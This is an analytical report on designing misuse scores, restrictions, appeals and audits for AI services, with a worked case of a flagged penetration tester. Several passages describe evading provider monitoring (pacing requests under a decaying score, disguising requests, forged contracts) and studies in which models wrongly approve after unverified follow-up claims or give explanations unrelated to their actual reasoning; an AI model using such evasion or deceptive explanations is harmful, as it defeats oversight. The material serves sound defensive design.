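The figures seem to be a compromise between lenders, who want information, and debtors, who want a fresh start. Congress set the bankruptcy limit at 14 years in 1970 and cut it to ten in 1978, when it rewrote bankruptcy law. Old bankruptcies can still be informative after ten years. David Musto (2004) studied people whose bankruptcies had just disappeared from their files. Their credit scores and limits rose, but they later fell behind on payments more often than their earlier scores had implied. A legislature can reasonably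 accept losing some useful information to give debtors a fresh start.

For a debt in collection, the seven-year credit reporting period runs from around the time the borrower first fell behind, so selling the debt doesn't restart it. AI providers need a similar rule. A new flag should add to the score without resetting the age of earlier flags.

The EU's GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, rather than setting a fixed period. In *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22*, decided in December 2023 on the same day as the ruling on SCHUFA's scores, the CJEU applied the GDPR to old insolvencies. Two Germans had gone through a procedure that released them from their remaining debts. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* explains that the public insolvency register showed this for six months, but SCHUFA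 kept it for three years, the period in the credit agencies' own code of conduct.

The CJEU held that a private agency may not keep a record of someone's release from debt for longer than the public register does. The release is meant to let people return to economic life, and SCHUFA's record still counted against them. They could have it deleted after six months. The industry's code didn't make SCHUFA's longer retention lawful, so an agreement among AI providers probably wouldn't make a seven-year period lawful in Europe either.

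No public register of AI flags exists, so a court would have no six-month benchmark. The provider would have to pass the three-stage test described in Thomas Helbing's summary of the ruling. It must have a legitimate interest, the data must be necessary for that interest, and the user's interests must not outweigh it. The provider can easily meet this test when it keeps enough information to recognise a banned user while a justified ban lasts. Keeping an innocent user's scores for seven years to improve a classifier is harder to defend, because the provider could remove the user's name first.

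### How fast past conduct stops predicting

Criminologists have measured how long an old offence helps predict a new one. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) followed people first arrested in New York in 1980 and asked when their risk of another arrest fell to that of other people their age. This took 3.8 years for 18-year-olds arrested for burglary and 7.7 years for those arrested for robbery. Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway (2006) found in Philadelphia data that after six or seven years without an offence, people with a record were only slightly more likely to offend than people without one.

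Both studies support letting scores expire, and the gap between burglary and robbery supports setting different expiry periods for different conduct. But the studies' numbers don't apply to AI accounts, because an arrest usually follows an actual crime, while 96% of flagged accounts in the earlier example of a service with 100 million accounts belonged to innocent people.

A provider can measure how quickly a flag loses predictive value by tracking accounts that it left unrestricted after one flag and counting how many turn out to be misusing the service in each later month. If the count is 8 in 1,000 in the first month, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and almost zero among accounts that were never flagged, then the flag's predictive value halves about every month. The provider should count only misuse that a reviewer has confirmed. If it counted new flags instead, a virologist whom the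 classifier misreads every few weeks would make old flags seem to predict misuse. It must also allow for misusers who abandon their accounts, because their absence from later counts makes old flags seem less predictive than they are.

### A score that halves

A simple way to apply such a measurement is to let every flag lose half its weight in a fixed time, the half-life:

score = sum over all flags of *w* × (½)^(*a*/*h*)

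Here *w* is the flag's starting weight, *a* its age in days and *h* the half-life in days. The provider restricts the account when the score reaches a threshold and lifts the restriction when the score falls below it. If the account gets no new flags, the restriction lasts another *h* × log₂(score ÷ threshold) days.

Suppose an account gets five flags of weight 1 on day 0, the threshold is 3 and the half-life is 30 days. The account clears after 30 × log₂(5/3), or about 22 days. If the user gets one more flag on day 20, the old flags' combined weight has decayed to 3.15 and the new flag raises the score to 4.15. The score then takes another 14 days to fall to 3, so the account clears on day 34.

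| Rule | Five flags on day 0 | One more flag on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags count fully for 30 days, then not at all | Clears on day 30 | Still clears on day 30 |
| Any new flag restarts a 30-day restriction | Clears on day 30 | Clears on day 50 |
| Flags halve every 30 days | Clears on day 22 | Clears on day 34 |

If the provider restarts the restriction, one borderline request on day 20 counts as much as the original five. Under the 30-day window, that request has no effect. Halving gives it some effect, and the provider can give a request for working ransomware a higher starting weight than a vague question about hacking.

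A half-life helps people less when their ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier. The virologist in the earlier example collects about ten flags in six months, or one every 18 days. If they arrive evenly, her score peaks at about 2.9 and she narrowly avoids restriction. But if two arrive a day apart during a busy week, it reaches 3.8 and she loses access for about 11 days. Waiting lowers her score only until the next flag, so she needs the provider to correct its assessment of her work.

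### Attackers who wait

An attacker who knows the half-life can space out misuse to keep the score below the threshold. The table shows how many evenly spaced flags of weight 1 an attacker could collect in a year without reaching a threshold of 3.

| Half-life | Five flags clear after | Flags a year without restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 days | About 89 |
| 30 days | 22 days | About 20 |
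| 180 days | 133 days | About 3 |

Expiry lets someone wait for their score to fall and then resume misuse, though this problem is smaller than it looks. The provider can still block each dangerous answer, and it doesn't have to publish the half-life or the threshold. Someone with a free account also has little reason to wait weeks when they can try to open another one. Waiting is mainly useful when an account is hard to replace, such as one that OpenAI has approved for Daybreak, and a longer half-life makes sense for those accounts.

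A second, slower score can catch patient attackers. Suppose the provider also keeps a score with a 180-day half-life and a threshold of 8. Someone who gets a flag every 18 days stays below 3 on the fast score but passes 8 on the slow one with the twelfth flag, on day 198. The virologist gets flags at the same pace and would pass 8 too, so the provider should send accounts that cross the slow threshold to a reviewer and not restrict them automatically.

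Neither score helps if the classifier never flags the attacker. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, partly because some attacks appear only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists examples that include state-sponsored espionage and jailbreaks that try hundreds of slight variations on a prompt. Thirty days is enough to catch the jailbreaks, but an espionage group that takes one innocent-looking step every six weeks would never have two steps in the log at once. Keeping everyone's conversations for years might expose a few such groups, but it would greatly reduce everyone else's privacy.

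### What a successful appeal should change

Suppose a penetration tester's five flags all came from one authorised job, and she wins her appeal on day 5. If the provider lifts the restriction but leaves the flags, they still add up to 2.8 on day 25. One new flag that day restricts her for another ten days, even though a reviewer has accepted that the first five were wrong. If the provider removes those five from the score, her score after the new flag is 1.

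The provider can keep a note of the reviewer's finding to help it count its errors and recognise the same kind of work next time, but the note should carry no weight against her. The correction must also reach every system that copied the flag and any block on a safety identifier. If the reviewer decides that she broke a rule but posed little danger, he can lower the flags' weight instead of removing them. Five flags cut from 1 to 0.2 each would total only 1, even on the first day.

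Old flags should keep losing weight in the score while a user waits for a decision on an appeal. Otherwise, a slow appeals team would prolong the restrictions on everyone who appealed.

### Rescoring old flags when the classifier changes

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter complained of losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of candidates for offensive security jobs. OpenAI rejected the appeal and said it would not consider another. The post gives only the recruiter's side, but if the recruiter is right and OpenAI later corrects the classifier, the ban will stay in place unless OpenAI also reviews its past decisions.

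Providers change their classifiers often. OpenAI describes its cyber safeguards as "still being calibrated" and expects them to flag some legitimate work. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for giving Claude Fable 5 safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it warned that making them visible would temporarily mean more false positives, and said it was tuning its biology and cyber classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. If flags from that period still count, users' risk scores reflect errors that Anthropic had already set out to fix.

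A provider that replaces a classifier should therefore run the new one on every stored conversation whose flag still counts. In the earlier example, the old classifier flagged 4,500 misused accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. If the new classifier flags the same misused accounts and repeats only one in ten of the false flags, about 14,500 accounts remain flagged. The share of correct flags rises from 4% to 31%, and about 90,000 innocent users lose their flags without having to appeal.

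The provider needs to store the classifier's version with each flag so that it can find the flags a faulty version produced. It also needs the conversations to rescore those flags with a new classifier, and it should drop any flag whose conversations it has already deleted. For customers whose content OpenAI never holds, the new classifier would have to run on the customers' own storage.

A new classifier may also find misuse that the old one missed. If an old request for working malware broke the provider's rules at the time, the provider can fairly act on it, but a person should read the conversation first because the user may have since changed jobs or finished the project. The provider shouldn't add flags for conduct that it banned only later, because the user couldn't have known that the rules would change.

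## A full procedure, worked through for one flagged account

If a provider takes 40 days to decide an appeal against a 30-day restriction, the user gets the answer after the restriction has ended. Providers therefore have to set the deadlines for notice, access, appeal and expiry together. The table lists proposed limits for four restrictions and for a referral to the police. A provider could change most of these limits by a few days, as long as it publishes its limits and keeps to them.

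| Measure | Notice | Access | Contestation | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra checks | On screen as they start | Category and dates at once; flagged conversations within 7 days of a request | Staff review after 14 days, or within 7 days of an appeal; the checks end if it is late | At the latest, 30 days after the last flag |
| Stricter refusals | Message the same day | Tier, category and dates at once; conversations within 3 days of a request | New reviewer decides an appeal within 7 days; normal service returns if the decision is late | At the latest, 60 days after the last flag |
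| Lost capability | Message the same day | Category and dates at once; conversations within 1 day of an appeal | Staff review within 2 days; new reviewer decides an appeal within 5 days; late cases go to an outside reviewer | Cyber: at the latest, 90 days after the last flag. Biology: a fresh staff decision every 90 days |
| Ban | Message the same day, when a suspension starts | Category and dates at once; the file within 3 days of an appeal | Second review within 7 days, before the ban becomes permanent; users have six months to appeal and get a decision in 10 working days | Fresh review on request after one year |
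| Referral to police | Within 7 days of the end of secrecy | Summary of reasons within 30 days of the notice | Two reviewers beforehand, within hours if someone is in danger; complaints decided within 30 days | Secrecy ends after 90 days unless two people renew it |

The provider notifies a user when it restricts the account, not when its classifier first flags it. In the earlier example, about 18% of innocent users collect at least one flag in six months, and warning all of them would teach people to ignore warnings. The provider first discloses only the misuse category. It gives the list of flagged conversations only to users who ask for it or appeal, because the list would help attackers more than the category does.

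Reviewers have less time to decide an appeal over a lost capability than over the two milder measures, because the user loses more each day. They have longer for a ban, even though it harms the user more, because the decision is permanent and they need to look at the whole account. A missed deadline ends only the two mildest measures, so attackers can't regain dangerous capabilities by flooding the appeals team. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". A better instruction would be to decide the case afresh.

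The expiry dates are backstops, because a decaying score usually falls below its threshold sooner. A ban doesn't end when the score falls, so the user can ask for another review after a year, when the classifier and the user's circumstances may both have changed.

OpenAI already has staff review a case before it notifies the police, but it doesn't mention later notifying the person it reported, a step the table adds.

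The blocks on safety identifiers described in OpenAI's *Safety checks* can't follow this table until the company is able to lift them.

### A penetration tester, from first flag to restored access

Teresa is a fictional freelance penetration tester. An online shop has hired her to attack its payment server. Her AI provider gives each flag a weight of 1, which halves every 30 days. The provider starts extra checks when an account's score reaches 3 and withdraws cyber capabilities at 4.

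On 4 March the classifier flags one of her conversations. The provider doesn't restrict her, so she hears nothing. Three more flags by 7 March bring her score to 3.9, and a message tells her that extra checks have started. Two more on 9 March raise it to 5.7. The provider withdraws her cyber capabilities and sends this notice:

> We turned off advanced cybersecurity help on your account today, 9 March. You can still use the rest of your account, with the extra checks that began on 7 March. The main reason is a series of requests for exploit code between 4 and 9 March. An automated system made this decision, and a member of staff will review it by 11 March. If you had permission for this work, you can send us proof now. You can see the conversations we flagged, and you can appeal until 9 September.

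Teresa is busy at the client's office and misses the message. On 11 March a reviewer reads the flagged conversations and the ones around them. He sees skilled attempts to break into a real payment server and no sign of permission, so he upholds the restriction, which is reasonable on the evidence he has.

She appeals on 12 March and receives her file the next day. It contains her tier, the reviewer's note that he found no evidence of permission, and this list:

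| Date | Conversation | Suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Finding outdated software on the shop's server | Searching for targets |
| 6 March (two flags) | Exploits for two published flaws in that software | Exploit code |
| 7 March | An exploit for a home router | Exploit code |
| 9 March (two flags) | Combining the exploits to reach customer records | Exploit chaining |

The reviewer tells her in a note what is missing. She sends her contract, which names the server and covers 1 to 19 March, and gives the name of the shop's head of IT. She adds that the router is her own.

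A second reviewer takes the case. He finds the shop's phone number on its website, not in the contract, and calls. The head of IT confirms the job and, at the reviewer's request, puts a code on the payment server to show that the shop controls it.

On 15 March the reviewer removes the five flags about the server, because the classifier had wrongly flagged authorised work. He can't confirm who owns the router, so he leaves that flag in place. The account holder's score falls to 0.8, and both restrictions end that day. The provider tells her that the five flags were wrong and that similar work could trigger the classifier again. It records the contract's scope and end date on her account for anyone who reviews a later flag, and sends the case to the team that maintains the classifier.

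If Teresa had waited instead of appealing, her cyber capabilities would have returned on about 24 March, but the old flags would still have counted toward her score. On 2 April, one new flag from her next job would have raised her score to 4.3, and she would have lost those capabilities again. After the appeal, the same flag raises her score only to 1.5.

### An attacker who sends the same requests

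Suppose a man who plans to rob the same shop sends the same requests as Teresa on the same days. He gets the same score, notices and restrictions, and the first reviewer can't tell them apart.

From the notices, he learns that the provider detected his requests for exploit code and roughly how long it took. He could have worked out much of this from losing access. He learns more from the file. If he disguised four other requests as coursework and they are missing from the list, he knows the disguise worked, which is probably the most useful thing he gets from the procedure. A reviewer who suspects a disguise can show him every conversation from those days without marking the flagged ones, but some disguises will fool the reviewer too.

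To get his access back, he forges a contract and gives an accomplice's phone number. The reviewer calls the shop's public number instead, and the shop has never heard of him. If he hadn't appealed, his cyber capabilities would have returned on about 24 March. Now the provider has good evidence that he is planning an attack. It suspends his account and makes the ban permanent after a second review.

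The provider can also warn the shop and, if two reviewers agree, refer him to the police. His notice cites exploit code and a false document but doesn't mention the referral.

Reviewers will sometimes accept a forgery. If they accept one in 20, an attacker who tries with 20 accounts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But he needs a plausible contract for every account, and a company that will vouch for him when the reviewer calls. Reviewers who compare contracts across appeals may notice repeated wording. It is usually easier to open a new account or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching.

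### Why an identity check doesn't clear a flag

Providers also use identity checks and trusted access to distinguish legitimate users from attackers. Anthropic's April 2026 help page, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, describes identity checks that users may face when they try to use certain capabilities.

An identity check helps when the provider doubts who controls an account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that Google had suspended a developer's account in November. Google attributed the suspension to its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, called it "a mistake on our part" and said it was expanding text-message verification so that more people could recover their accounts themselves. Text-message verification suits this error because receiving a code on the right phone is evidence that the owner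 controls the account.

The provider's classifier got the purpose of Teresa's requests wrong, and an identity check would not correct that error. The provider never doubted who she was, and her score would still be 5.7 after the check. An attacker with a genuine passport would also pass it.

Trusted access changes what a model will do for an approved user, but approval doesn't establish that earlier flags were wrong. Approved users also need a way to dispute decisions. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide for the Daybreak programme that their requests may still be blocked, and tells them to contact Support if this happens to clearly defensive work.

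Many people can't use the programme or get little from it. Independent researchers can't apply for the tier that loosens refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Individuals need a physical security key, and OpenAI currently rejects two TrustKey models. Someone without an accepted identity document can't complete an identity check, even if their work is innocent. If verification fails, Support can't override the result or give details of the checks. OpenAI may also deactivate the account of anyone who doesn't complete a required identity or age check.

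OpenAI has also made mistakes in its verification process. After correcting a technical issue, it removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected accounts. It apologised but told those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. An appeal would instead require OpenAI to show why each person should lose access.

Proof of identity can still support an appeal, for example by showing that Teresa is the person named in her contract. It should be optional, because other evidence can be better. Placing a code on the tested server is stronger evidence of permission than a passport, and a researcher without accepted documents can do it. The reviewer should still call the server's owner, since an attacker who has already broken in could also place the code.

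### What the appeals cost

In the example service with 100 million accounts, 6,275 accounts remain restricted after the first review. If 30% of their owners appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the work comes to about 630 hours, or 16 weeks for one person.

About 32% of these owners are innocent, so the appeal rate would be roughly 30% if nearly all of them appealed and no misusers did. Anthropic received only 3.5 appeals per 100 bans in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the work would take about 73 hours.

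Twenty minutes is enough to read a few conversations and a short letter, but not to track down a client. If one appeal in ten needs another two hours, the total rises to about 1,000 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $60,000, which a service of this size can easily afford.

If 30% of the users Anthropic banned in those six months had appealed, reviewing the 3.4 million appeals at 20 minutes each would have taken about 1,100 people working full time. Clearer notices will probably lead more people to appeal, which gives providers a strong reason to automate the reviews.

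### AI models as first reviewers

Automated appeals can go wrong, as some have on social media. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people Meta bans by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not allow another appeal. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, and she could reach only chatbots.

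Models are nevertheless getting closer to human reviewers in accuracy. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers did better overall than every model tested at sorting content for advertisers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compared models and people in two policy areas, using a measure that combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three model judgments came within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one area and 0.6 points in the other. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points, which supports a second human review before a ban. But both studies tested judgments about content, while appeals over misuse scores often depend on the user's purpose, which may not be visible in the messages.

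Appeals also usually add a new claim after a refusal, which can make an AI reviewer more likely to approve something it shouldn't. For *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 130 requests, such as insurance claims, that a model should have refused because one piece of evidence was missing. The invented customer then said they had it. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on, wrongly approved 22.4% of requests when the customer said this after its refusal, but 3.0% when the same words came with a fresh request. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, approved none.

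Arguments, emotional appeals and insults without new facts hardly affected the models. By contrast, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording led models to give flawed solutions higher marks. The difference may come from newer models or from the clear written rules that Yao and colleagues supplied. For a provider using similar rules, a user who falsely claims to have attached a contract is probably a bigger risk than one who writes an angry letter.

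Telling the model that everything the customer writes is unverified reduced wrong approvals after a refusal to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families. But the instruction can make a model reject good evidence. When a message in the conversation confirmed the missing item, Haiku with reasoning approved 75% of requests with the instruction and 97% without it. Yao and colleagues recommend verifying new evidence and adding it to the official record before the model decides, so in Teresa's case someone would call the shop first.

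Skilled writing could also matter in close cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents a test of how much a model's legal decisions depend on the quality of the advocate, using 15 cases that divided human judges. A provider could adapt it by submitting the same contract with a clumsy letter and a polished one, then checking whether the decision changes.

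Having a person approve the model's draft doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that models can give convincing reasons that don't reflect how they reached a decision, and that fluent explanations lead human moderators to accept more errors. One remedy it discusses is showing the moderator a counter-explanation alongside the model's explanation.

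A provider can reasonably let a model end extra checks on its own, because a mistake there does little harm. It can also use models to assemble files and compare names and dates. A person should decide every rejection and every appeal over a more serious measure. Any model that reviews appeals should differ from the one that flagged the conversations, so it is less likely to repeat a misreading.

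The model also needs a way to pass on cases it may get wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes training a second model to identify these cases from signals in the first model's output.

### Signs of failure, and figures for an auditor

A provider can follow every step of this procedure and still correct very few mistakes. The table lists warning signs, each with a figure that would help an outside auditor test it.

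| Failure | Sign | Figure to request |
|---|---|---|
| Template replies | Users with different cases get identical rejections | Share of rejections that address the user's evidence |
| Reviewers who never disagree with the classifier | Almost every restriction stands | Share of planted innocent accounts that reviewers clear |
| Appeals that succeed only after publicity | Users get accounts back once their posts spread | Success rates and waiting times with and without publicity |
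| Mass appeals by attackers | Many new accounts send near-identical letters or contracts | Share of duplicate appeals, and the delay for other users |
| Corrections that don't last | The same work triggers another restriction | Share of successful appellants restricted again within 90 days |

The security recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés suspected that OpenAI had rejected the appeal with a template reply. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter recognised the reply's wording from other users' posts about unrelated cases. OpenAI had said it would consider no further appeals, but after the public post a support agent moved the case to a support ticket.

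Another case ended better for the user. OpenAI banned a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse" on 23 October 2026. He said he had only been reverse engineering his own devices, and he had recently published his work on a Samsung television. The Chinese news article *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026) recounts the public outcry that followed. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored his account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, but didn't explain the mistake in its email.

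He wasn't the only person affected. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of such bans to 12 October and quotes an OpenAI engineer who called the blocks "mostly accidental". OpenAI might have restored @log4j's account even without the outcry. An auditor could test this by checking whether it also reconsidered similar bans on people with no audience. Wrongful bans also harm safety, because some researchers are moving to open-weight models, where no provider can watch for misuse.

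To handle mass appeals, a provider can limit each account to one open appeal and review near-identical appeals together. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process "may also result in action". Such action is fair when a user submits forged documents, but losing an appeal should never raise a user's score, because innocent people would then be afraid to appeal.

The auditor can also use successful appeals to test a provider's claims about accuracy. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat each reversal on the original evidence as a mistake that the company has admitted. The number of reversals is then a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, whoever chooses to appeal. A company has exceeded its promised maximum error rate *b* if:

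(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

Here *D* is the number of decisions, *R* is the number of those that the company later reversed, and *ε* is the share of reversals that weren't admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures or reversals based on new evidence.

Anthropic's 42,000 reversals and 11.4 million bans in early 2026 give a minimum error rate of 0.37%, if every reversal was an admission of error and concerned a ban from that period. Its Transparency Hub gives no target for this rate. If Anthropic had promised a rate of at most 0.3%, it would have broken that promise unless more than about 19% of the reversals had other explanations.

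Teresa's reversal wouldn't count in this calculation, because she won with a contract that the first reviewer hadn't seen. A low count doesn't prove that decisions were accurate, because a provider can lower it by granting fewer appeals. If a provider lets only 2% of restricted users appeal, it can reverse at most 2% of its decisions, however many were wrong.

For each type of restriction, the auditor should therefore also ask for:

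- the number of accounts restricted, the number notified and the number able to appeal;
- appeals decided, with separate counts for reversals on the original evidence, reversals on new evidence and accounts restored without a decision;
- the median wait, the longest waits and the number of missed deadlines;
- the share of innocent accounts in a random sample;
- the number of flags that still counted after a reviewer had rejected them;
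- the maximum error rate that the provider announced before the period began.

The auditor should draw the random sample and choose the planted accounts herself, because a provider could choose easy ones.
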